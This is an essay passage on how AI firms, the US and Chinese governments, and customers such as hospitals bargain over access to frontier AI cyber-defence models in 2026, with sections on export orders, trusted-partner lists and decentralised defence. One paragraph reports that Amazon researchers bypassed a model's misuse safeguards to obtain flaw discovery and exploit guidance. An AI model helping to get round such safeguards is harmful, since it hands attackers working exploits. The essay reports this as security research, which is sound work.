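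These cases are a poor match for a single hospital, because an AI firm would lose almost nothing if one hospital left. Clients such as South Korea had leverage because their patron needed their particular location. A national health service is in a better position than a single hospital, because it is a large customer, can attract press attention and has a government that writes laws. Small hospitals could also gain leverage by combining. If a firm would lose 2 from the departure of any one of twenty hospitals, it would lose 40 if they all left together. This would help only if the hospitals stayed united when the firm offered one of them a discount.

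### Starlink in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine gave a private company the sort of power that theorists had mostly studied in states. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, runs Starlink, a satellite internet network. Russia's invasion in February 2022 began with a cyberattack that disabled many of the satellite modems Ukraine relied on. Two days later a Ukrainian minister publicly asked Musk for help, and SpaceX switched on the service within hours. Ukrainian soldiers soon depended on it to talk to each other and to direct drones and artillery.

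In September 2022, Ukraine asked Musk to extend Starlink coverage near Crimea so that sea drones could attack the Russian fleet, and he refused. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk first said he had switched off existing coverage. Isaacson later corrected this, saying that the area had no coverage and Musk had declined a request to extend it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Musk had also ordered engineers to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine during a counteroffensive that same month, a report SpaceX called inaccurate. Even if the Reuters report is wrong, one businessman decided whether a military operation could go ahead.

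SpaceX also asked the Pentagon to pay for the service. In September 2022 it said that it could not fund the service indefinitely and estimated the cost for the next twelve months at nearly $400 million. Musk backed down in public after the request leaked, but by June 2023 the company had a Pentagon contract.

These two episodes involve different kinds of power. The contract resembles the bargaining example, except that the American government paid on behalf of a client that had no good alternative. Over Crimea, Musk asked for nothing. He said he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war, and it is not clear that any payment would have changed his mind. A protector can therefore shape what a client does by limiting how the service works, without demanding a concession. AI developers routinely do this when they set a model's permitted uses.

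Ukraine's position improved somewhat as others began helping to pay for Starlink. By 2025 Poland was contributing about $50 million a year. In March of that year Musk wrote that Ukraine's front line would collapse if he turned Starlink off. Poland's foreign minister replied that his country would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable, and Musk said he would never turn Starlink off. Poland could threaten SpaceX with lost business, but it could not have replaced Starlink quickly, because no European network had nearly as many satellites.

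### Microsoft and the International Criminal Court

In February 2025 President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, after the court had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. European officials saw this as what they had feared, an American company disabling an international court.

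Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave a different account, saying that the company had at no point stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft also said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. In both accounts, Khan lost his Microsoft email and the court as a whole kept its services. Neither account makes clear who took the decisive step, or whether Microsoft would have acted alone if the court had objected.

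A company that faces legal penalties for serving a client has a believable reason to stop, even if it would rather keep the client. When those penalties would cost the company more than losing the client's business, the client can no longer rely on the company's financial interest in staying.

Yet the pressure did not produce the concession Washington wanted. In July 2025 the court's judges rejected Israel's request to withdraw the warrant. In October the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. Losing an email account caused real trouble, but giving way would have undermined the court's purpose. Email also has substitutes, while security monitoring would have been harder to replace quickly.

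Tsiporah Fried argues in *Who Governs the Machine?* that once AI systems are critical infrastructure, a provider has leverage simply because it can suspend access. The court's experience suggests, however, that the ability to hurt someone yields a concession only if the victim would rather concede than bear the harm or find a substitute. Using that ability also teaches others to prepare, as Europe's alarm over a "kill switch" showed in June 2026, when two Anthropic models suddenly became unavailable.

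### Are AI firms running a protection racket?

In April 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and offered it to selected defenders, OpenAI's Sam Altman accused Anthropic of using fear to market the model. Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos* quotes him comparing Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then sells a shelter for $100 million, "but only if we pick you as a customer". Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, but objected that fear is an effective way to justify leaving control of AI to a few supposedly trustworthy people.

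The price in the joke is misleading because it seems to come from the $100 million in usage credits that Anthropic offered the programme's members, not from a sum they had to pay. OpenAI also sells defence to clients it selects, so Altman's description would apply to OpenAI as much as to Anthropic.

The first question in Tilly's test is whether the danger is real. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, OpenAI at first held back GPT-2, an early language model, as too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it had warned of never appeared after release. Some critics suspected that the secrecy around Mythos was a marketing gimmick too. Exaggerating the danger would let a protector charge more. In the first row of the bargaining example, a client who believes protection is worth 150 instead of 100 will pay a premium of 65 instead of 40.

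The evidence for Mythos's dangerous capabilities is stronger than it was for GPT-2's. Government testers measured its skills, and Mozilla and others fixed real flaws it had found. In August 2026 AI companies joined more than 100 signatories of an open letter warning hospitals and other organisations of AI-enabled attacks (CBS News, *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window" to defend against AI cyber threats*). Some signatories sell defences, but the attacks that officials reported that autumn supported the warning. Most of those attacks used familiar weaknesses, however, and the experts in Johnson's *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (2026) say that established security controls can manage most of the risk, so a salesperson who tells a hospital that only a frontier model can protect it is overstating the case.

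AI firms sell defence against a danger they help produce, because their own models can be used in attacks. They argue that rivals would develop the same capabilities anyway, so it is better for defenders to have them first. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected further improvements in capabilities that help both attackers and defenders.

Events have mostly supported this reply. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reports that Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, considered Glasswing necessary and expected open-weight models to catch up in about six months. Platformer's author discloses being engaged to an Anthropic employee, but Stamos's estimate was close, since GLM-5.3 caught up in about five months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month as Mythos Preview. The world would probably have faced much the same danger at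 about the same time even if Anthropic had never trained its model.

The reply that others would have gone ahead anyway is weaker when all the leading firms give it. Each can say so truthfully, but together they set the pace of development. Open-weight developers may also learn from the leaders' models. Suppose attackers obtained these skills in September 2026, but would have obtained them in September 2027 without the leaders' work. The leaders would then be responsible for an extra year of danger. The one-year figure is invented, and no one knows the true figure, but it is unlikely to be zero.

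AI firms differ from Tilly's racketeer, who threatens to do the damage himself and makes sure that people who don't pay are worse off. Anthropic does not attack those it leaves out, and they too benefit from published patches. Monitoring and restricted access are closer to what the racketeer sells, because only clients get them. This gives a firm a reason to prefer services it can withdraw over lasting fixes, even if it never threatens anyone.

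Some critics object to the arrangement even though they accept that the firms mean well. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) treats holding the model back as evidence of seriousness, but objects that a private company was making decisions about critical infrastructure by itself. It also argues that more researchers should have access, because fifty companies could not replace the knowledge spread across the whole research community, including people who study medical devices. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* goes further and calls the restrictions excessive and probably bad for security in the long run.

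If a firm released a model with strong attacking skills to everyone and kept the matching defences for paying clients, Tilly's label would fit much better. In April Anthropic did nearly the opposite by withholding the dangerous model and paying for much of its early defensive use. But that was an introductory offer, and a protector's price matters most once clients rely on the protector. Lane's measure of tribute would show whether the firms later exploit that reliance, but calculating it requires knowing what the protection costs to supply, and outsiders can see only the price.

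## Does the leverage belong to the firm or to its government?

An AI firm can set the price of its protection, but its host government, the government with legal authority over it, may decide who can buy that protection. In June 2026 the United States ordered Anthropic to limit who could buy, and OpenAI accepted similar limits without an order. Washington got more from the two firms that year than it gave them. Foreign governments that wanted the same models had to wait or go without, but there is no public evidence that any changed a policy to get access.

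### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. Six months later the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use", according to Security Boulevard's *NSA Confirms Use of Anthropic's Mythos Despite Pentagon Blacklist* (2026). Anthropic refused because it wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. In late February the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. President Trump separately ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to remove it from existing systems.

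Anthropic could withhold its permission and the Pentagon could withhold its own and its contractors' business, but neither gave way. The Pentagon had another supplier, since OpenAI signed a contract for classified systems a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business because it had many other customers.

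The Pentagon relied on two legal designations, and the courts have split over them. In August a federal judge in California found one to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. That ruling supports restrictions on the use of Claude by the military and by contractors doing Pentagon work (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering a further challenge.

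### The government wants a model it has banned

In April, Anthropic had Mythos Preview, which other parts of the government wanted. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Anthropic's Dario Amodei to discuss it. Ground News' *US Security Agency Adopts Anthropic AI Amid Pentagon’s ‘Supply Chain Risk’ Warning*, a digest of press reports, quotes the White House calling the meeting "productive and constructive". Trump told reporters he had "no idea" about the meeting.

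According to unnamed sources, the NSA was already using the model, even though the NSA is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), also citing unnamed sources, reports that the civilian cyber agency CISA did not have it. If these reports are right, the agency that breaks foreign codes got the model before the one that helps protect civilian networks, such as those of hospitals.

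These weeks provide the best evidence that a firm can gain power over its own government. Two months after Trump's ban, senior officials were negotiating with Anthropic and at least one agency was reportedly ignoring the ban. But Anthropic has gained little from this, because the Pentagon kept the designation and went on defending it in court.

Anthropic's warnings about Mythos also gave officials a reason to control it, since a government that believes a company has an indispensable weapon is unlikely to leave that weapon alone. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later said on a podcast that Amodei had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) quotes Sacks as adding that this "got everyone really worried".

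### A voluntary scheme

On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. Under its text, which appears in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), officials had 60 days to set up a voluntary scheme with three parts:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of models' cyber skills, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
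2. A developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

The order counts the 30 days from the release to trusted partners, though news reports often describe them as a wait before public release, which may come much later. Trump also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate.

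The order states that its model-testing section does not authorize compulsory licensing. The law firm WilmerHale concluded in *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* that developers kept control over when to release a model. According to a legal analysis in Just Security, licensing would have required a statute that the order does not invoke. Formally, then, a firm could withhold a model from the government and still sell it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues instead that the scheme was a form of involuntary approval from the start.

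### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released two new models on 9 June, Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for a small number of Glasswing partners. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, barring it from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, even to its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg News report carried by News Times.

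Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it disagreed but would comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

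The reason for the order is disputed. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and runs much of its computing, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then tested weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and found that they could do the same. Alex Stamos, who had reviewed an analysis of the research, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the order.

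The administration says Amazon raised a concern that Anthropic failed to take seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* mentions a second reported motive, that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. Other agencies had no formal chance to test either argument beforehand. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reports.

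### An untested legal power

Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule meant to keep goods from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), says this was the first time Commerce had treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology, and the first time it had treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export. A bill now before Congress would create the power that Lutnick assumed he had.

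An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. But the controls lasted only 18 days, less time than such a lawsuit usually takes. An order can therefore work even if a court would eventually strike it down, because a firm facing criminal penalties has to decide the same evening whether to obey.

This helps explain why Anthropic refused the Pentagon in February but gave way to Commerce in June. The Pentagon was threatening to stop buying from Anthropic, which could do without one large customer. Commerce was threatening to punish it for selling to others, and if Commerce objected, Anthropic could not lawfully serve any foreign customer with its best models.

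The White House's limits on Mythos 5 also did some harm to the government. Parts of the NSA lost access to the model, according to two unnamed sources in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026), though they may still have had earlier versions. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that Sacks warned that limiting access to American models went against Trump's strategy for the AI race. In the bargaining example, the more the supplier would lose from a break, the less it can demand. Here the government was threatening the break, and these losses may have made it more eager to settle.

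### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, and to their foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". As a result, for a few days a small number of organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while nobody could use the safer one.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In a letter seen by Reuters, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Commerce could bring back the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

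Anthropic's own account is more specific. It trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless programming requests. It also promised designated agencies:

- expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
- staff and a "significant" amount of compute for government testing and research
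- its reports on attackers before it publishes them
- notice of serious new ways around its safeguards

These promises are the clearest concession of the year, although some of them extend cooperation that began nearly two years earlier. The government's powers here resemble the two that Farrell and Newman describe in networks, which are closing a chokepoint and monitoring what passes through it. The government had already shown that it could close a chokepoint, and the settlement improved its ability to monitor.

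However, there is no sign that Anthropic gave up its limits on weapons and surveillance. The Pentagon dispute was still before the appeals court in September. Nobody has reported that officials tried to use the June order to win the February argument, and if they did, they failed.

### OpenAI gives way without an order

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but at the administration's request it began with about 20 customers. In a staff memo first reported by The Information, Sam Altman wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to a CNN story on the website of TV station KEYT. OpenAI publicly objected to making this "the long-term default", but it complied. About two weeks later, the administration approved a broad launch.

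The Center for American Progress considers the treatment of Anthropic an "implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". That is plausible, since OpenAI could see what might happen to a firm that displeased Commerce. But a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) says OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the order of 12 June, so its cooperation was not simply a reaction to Anthropic's punishment. OpenAI may also have expected to gain from good relations with a government that was fighting its main rival.

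### Who chooses the trusted partners?

The June order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July as Gold Eagle. Companies and agencies send in vulnerabilities, and the clearinghouse checks them, ranks them by urgency and coordinates the patches, so that several teams do not scan the same code. If it works, a hospital gets fixes sooner without having to join anything. The launch announcement does not mention any role in choosing who may use AI models.

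On 17 July, however, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and connects the change with Gold Eagle. A White House official denied the report, saying that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (Quartz, 2026).

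The evidence for government involvement is much stronger for June than for July:

| Date in 2026 | Who chose the users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Developers may choose partners together with the government | Published executive order |
| 26 June, Mythos 5 | Commerce listed the approved organisations | Letter that Axios saw, and Anthropic's confirmation |
| 26 June, GPT-5.6 | OpenAI shared the names of its partners with the government | OpenAI's announcement |
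| 26 June, GPT-5.6 | The government approved each customer | Altman's memo, as reported in the press |
| July, Glasswing and Daybreak | The White House decided | Two unnamed sources, whom an official contradicts |

The denial fits badly with what happened in June, when Lutnick personally approved a list of users. It could be literally true of July if the companies made the final choice, but only from names officials had already accepted. Anthropic wrote on 30 June that it was coordinating with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other partners, including those abroad. It had just regained its best products, so it had good reason to treat a suggestion from the government as an instruction.

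### Rules that few people have read

On 4 August the White House showed a select group of companies its framework for testing new models, which it does not plan to publish (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework would reportedly exempt lower-cost open models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) points out that the secrecy favours large firms, because they have read the rules and most open-source developers have not.

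By September, companies were eager to become trusted partners. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". But the criteria were unclear, and a hospital chain hoping for early access could not find out how to qualify.

Critics in Congress objected that the whole arrangement lacked a legal basis. In June, the Democratic representative Lori Trahan said it had "No law. No process. No oversight." The Center for American Progress raises the possibility of an administration giving one political party's organisation early access before an election and refusing the other. It has no evidence that this happened, but with both the list and the rules secret, nobody outside could rule it out.

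The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, lists basic matters that remained unclear, including which models the framework covers and whether participating developers may still share models with foreign governments.

By early December, Washington's influence reached beyond product launches. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, and the government was helping Anthropic review applicants for its highest tier of cyber access. The firms still made some large decisions themselves. Anthropic presented its November pause in training and releases as its own choice, and it had kept its limits on military use through nine months of pressure.

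### Europe waits for access

From Europe, it was often hard to tell whether the firm or its government was withholding a model. In May the European Commission had spent weeks trying to get Mythos Preview and had met Anthropic four or five times. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reports that Washington opposed wider access on security grounds. But Anthropic may have had its own reasons. Cambridge researcher Harry Law suggested that the company wanted experienced testers and few leaks, and that the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity" compared with Britain's AISI.

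OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's refusal that same month by offering its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to the Commission, European governments and businesses. George Osborne, a former British chancellor who now runs OpenAI's work with governments, said that laboratories "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". Anthropic's refusal therefore hurt the EU less than it would have if Anthropic had been the only supplier.

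Within two weeks in June, the American government restricted the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Competition between the two companies protects a European hospital that buys from both if one raises its price or goes bankrupt, but not if the American government delays foreign access.

The case of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, shows how delays can reduce the value of early access. Talks about giving it access to Mythos began in late May, and Anthropic agreed soon afterwards. ENISA started testing Mythos 5 only about three months later, after a long negotiation over terms and the American export order, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*. By then Mythos 5.1 was out, and ENISA did not get it. Open-weight models are four to seven months behind, so a three-month delay uses up between 43% and 75% of the head start that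 early access is supposed to give.

Even close allies could lose early access to new models. AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 either, according to an unnamed insider in Techzine's report. On 25 September, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted American officials to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the British did, "because they're American companies". AISI still published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, so it was not shut out permanently. But it now depends on a foreign government for access that it had previously arranged with the companies directly.

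### Did any government make a concession?

NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July would have been a natural place for the United States to trade access to its AI models for something else. Stanciuc (2026), in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, citing Politico, writes that Trump was arriving with "unusual leverage" because Washington decided which allies could use the best models. AI access was hardly on the official agenda. Three weeks earlier, at the G7 summit in France, Lutnick led meetings about widening access, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026). The accounts of these meetings do not describe the United States asking an ally for anything in return.

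The EU's record is similar. ENISA agreed to use Mythos 5 only for defence, but that is a condition on the service and did not require the EU to change any policy. By May, when Schaefer wrote, the Commission had not used its powers under the AI Act to declare the model a systemic risk. There is no evidence that it held back in exchange for access, and it may have lacked the information it needed.

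Governments rarely announce that they have given in, so some may have made concessions privately. They probably did not make large ones, because they had little to lose by waiting. The full cut-off lasted less than three weeks, older models kept working, and the attacks of 2026 mostly exploited familiar weaknesses. A government would be in a much weaker position if its hospitals relied on the restricted model for continuous monitoring during a serious attack.

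So the fourth link in the argument, from dependence to leverage, has some support, but the concessions on record came from American firms that depended on their government's permission to sell. No state is known to have made a concession because it depended on AI for protection.

### China as a supplier

The leading open-weight models come from China, which makes it the other large supplier of AI cyber skills. These models weaken American leverage by giving customers an alternative, but China gains less leverage than the United States loses because Beijing cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

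China could still withhold the next version. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts technology that developers have already made public. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. The ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

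The two governments targeted different kinds of supply. Lutnick's order stopped foreigners from using two models over the internet. The Chinese draft mainly covers moving the technology abroad and does not restrict access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Beijing also published its rules in draft before they took effect, while Anthropic had no warning of Lutnick's order.

Beijing could still refuse a simplified licence. If it did, models already downloaded would keep working but would fall behind newer ones. If the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete keeps doubling every 4.7 months, then a year after updates stopped, the best new models would handle tasks about six times as long as the best models could when the updates stopped. China's potential leverage would therefore grow slowly over months, whereas the American order took effect in an evening.

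Beijing also has a reason not to use this leverage. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, argues that the American restrictions "threaten to slow U.S. innovation" and hand foreign sales to Chinese companies. China would lose that opportunity if it made its own models look as unreliable as American ones.

### Who gained power in 2026?

Firms gained some power over states, mostly the power to refuse. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and kept the Commission waiting. But refusing is easier than getting a government to do something. Anthropic could not get the Pentagon to withdraw its designation of the company, and it could not keep its own products on sale when Commerce objected.

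The events better support the view that the host government captures much of the firms' power. Anthropic complied within hours when Washington made a demand backed by a legal threat, and OpenAI complied with a request. But the government has not captured all of that power. A judge ruled against one of its two Pentagon designations, and a court may reject its export-control theory. The government can also stop a model more easily than it can force a company to build or supply one, and its control matters less whenever an open-weight model catches up.

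It is too early to say that the firm and its government are both losing power because customers are turning elsewhere. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told G7 leaders that the June order showed the danger of relying on American models, and some European lawmakers called the order a "kill switch". The EU plans to have its own secure platform for testing advanced models by the end of 2026, but a testing platform does not replace the models, and ENISA kept seeking Mythos 5 throughout the dispute. G7 leaders talked about technological independence but could not ignore the leading American models, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Nobody has published figures showing that governments or hospitals have moved their security contracts away from American suppliers since June.

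## Can defence work without a few central suppliers?

A hospital that wants to rely less on large American suppliers could turn to decentralised defence, in which many independent actors supply protection, so that none of them can withdraw it from everyone. This could have stopped most of the attacks officials described in 2026, because the attackers mainly used known weaknesses. It is less suited to finding the most difficult flaws, and somebody still has to install the patches.

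### How individual efforts combine

A patch for a shared program is what economists call a public good. Once it exists, everyone can use it, including people who paid nothing towards it. People tend to supply too little of such goods because each can wait for someone else to pay. How serious the shortfall is depends on how individual efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, compared three rules, under which the result depends on the largest single effort (best shot), the smallest (weakest link) or the sum (total effort). Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to the protection of computer systems.

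Finding a flaw in common software is close to a best-shot task. Suppose a flaw has difficulty 8, and three teams can find flaws up to difficulty 3, 5 and 9. Only the strongest team finds it, and everyone gets the patch. Ten more teams at level 5 would add nothing. Now suppose the flaw would cost each of 100 hospitals £2,000 and the search costs £50,000. The search is worth £200,000 to the hospitals together, but none would pay for it alone.

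Patching hospitals is a weakest-link task if they share a network and an intruder in one can reach the rest. If 19 hospitals install a patch within a day and the twentieth takes 30 days, the whole network stays vulnerable for 30 days. The risk grows with the number of hospitals. If each hospital independently has a 2% chance of missing a critical patch, the chance that at least one misses it is 33% with 20 hospitals and 87% with 100.

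Reviewing many codebases is a total-effort task, in which everyone's contributions add up. If one company reviews 400 programs and fifty small teams each review eight others, they cover 800 in total. If the company leaves, the teams still cover half the programs, and another fifty small teams could cover the rest.

Hirshleifer expected free riding to be mildest under the weakest-link rule, where nobody can leave the job to others, and worst under the best-shot rule. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly supported this. But protection can still be poor under the weakest-link rule. In Varian's model, the member with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level of protection for everyone, and among hospitals that is probably a small one with old equipment. Money spent on the slowest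 hospital therefore does more for the network than money spent on the best.

Varian also finds that under total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work. Suppose secure code is worth ten times as much to a cloud company as to a hospital, and effort costs them the same. The company keeps working until the last £1 of effort brings it £1 of benefit. That effort would be worth only 10p to the hospital, so the hospital contributes nothing. A dominant supplier can therefore emerge even where many small ones could do the job equally well. The company also stops too early, because it ignores the 10p that each hospital would gain from another £1 of effort.

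### Ordinary precautions

The most dispersed defence is the ordinary kind, which each organisation carries out for itself and which doesn't require a frontier model. NCSC NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026), guidance from New Zealand's cyber agency, tells organisations to patch often, take systems off the internet where they can, watch for unusual behaviour and assume that someone will break in. Campus Cyber's *Mythos and Other Frontier Models* (2026), from a French cybersecurity body, also recommends dividing networks into segments and keeping robust backups.

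Taking systems off the internet can help a great deal. In the earlier example, a hospital that had fixed half of its 100 flaws faced a 92% chance that an attacker had a way in. If outsiders could reach only 20 of the 100 flaws, and half of those were fixed, the chance would fall to 40%, about the same as if the hospital had fixed 90% of all its flaws. An intruder who gets in with a stolen password could still reach the disconnected machines through the internal network, so that network also needs internal barriers.

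Patching is harder. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws* quotes Jen Roberts, an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H, as calling regional hospitals "target rich, but cyber poor" and saying that health care takes 491 days on average to patch software. Open-weight models lag the best closed models by four to seven months, so in 491 days they could match what the best closed model could do when the patch came out, then improve for at least nine more months.

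Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University argue in *Why blocking AI models won't stop the cyber threats they create* (CyberScoop, 2026) that testing and installing patches is harder than writing them. Campus Cyber worries that a "wall of continuous patching" could leave IT teams without time for other security work.

### Removing whole classes of flaws

Software makers could need fewer patches if they prevented some kinds of flaws. In C and C++, which most operating systems are written in, a program can read or write beyond the memory set aside for it, and attackers exploit such errors to run their own code. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Java prevent most of these errors by rejecting unsafe code before it runs or checking each memory access as it happens. Microsoft said in 2019 that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory-safety errors.

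Google began writing much of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old code alone. By its count, the share of Android's vulnerabilities that were memory-safety errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Google did not have to rewrite all the old code because engineers gradually find and fix its flaws, and most new flaws come from new code.

Memory-safe languages are free, and nobody can withdraw the protection they provide. But a hospital can't rewrite software that belongs to its suppliers. And if a programmer forgets to check permissions, a program written in a memory-safe language can still show a patient's record to the wrong person.

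Formal verification can rule out more flaws. Programmers state mathematically what a program must do and prove that the code does it, with a computer checking every step. In 2009 an Australian team proved this for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took about 20 person-years, including work on tools that others could reuse. Anyone can rerun the check without trusting the team. However, the proof covers only what the specification describes, and it assumes that the hardware works as intended. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, so verifying small, critical components is more realistic than verifying everything a hospital runs. AI could reduce the work both methods require by translating old code and writing proofs.

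### The AI Cyber Challenge

Old software will remain in use for decades, so defenders also need cheap ways to repair it. From 2023 to 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge with ARPA-H. Teams competed to build systems that find and repair flaws without human help. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025 and had to publish their code.

The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs, including curl and Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report that the systems ran for about 143 hours with nobody allowed to intervene. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. A typical system worked in four steps:

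1. It looked for inputs that made the program crash, by trying huge numbers of variations (fuzzing) and by having a language model read the code and suggest inputs.
2. It kept any input that caused a crash as proof of the flaw.
3. A language model wrote a patch.
4. The system rebuilt the program, checked that the input no longer caused a crash, and usually ran the program's own tests.

A patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Late or inaccurate submissions earned less.

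Together the teams found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes per patch on average, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). It also gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts every successful submission as a task, including proofs that a flaw exists and correct verdicts on bug reports as well as patches. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 per patched planted flaw. One good system would cost less than that, because the total covers seven teams working on the same flaws.

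Much of this did not depend on having the best model. In Zhang and colleagues' own tests, conventional fuzzing could find 34 of the 63 flaws. The winning system, Atlantis, gained much of its lead because it kept running after competitors had crashed. Zhang and colleagues estimate that reliably applying basic techniques would have been enough to finish in the top three.

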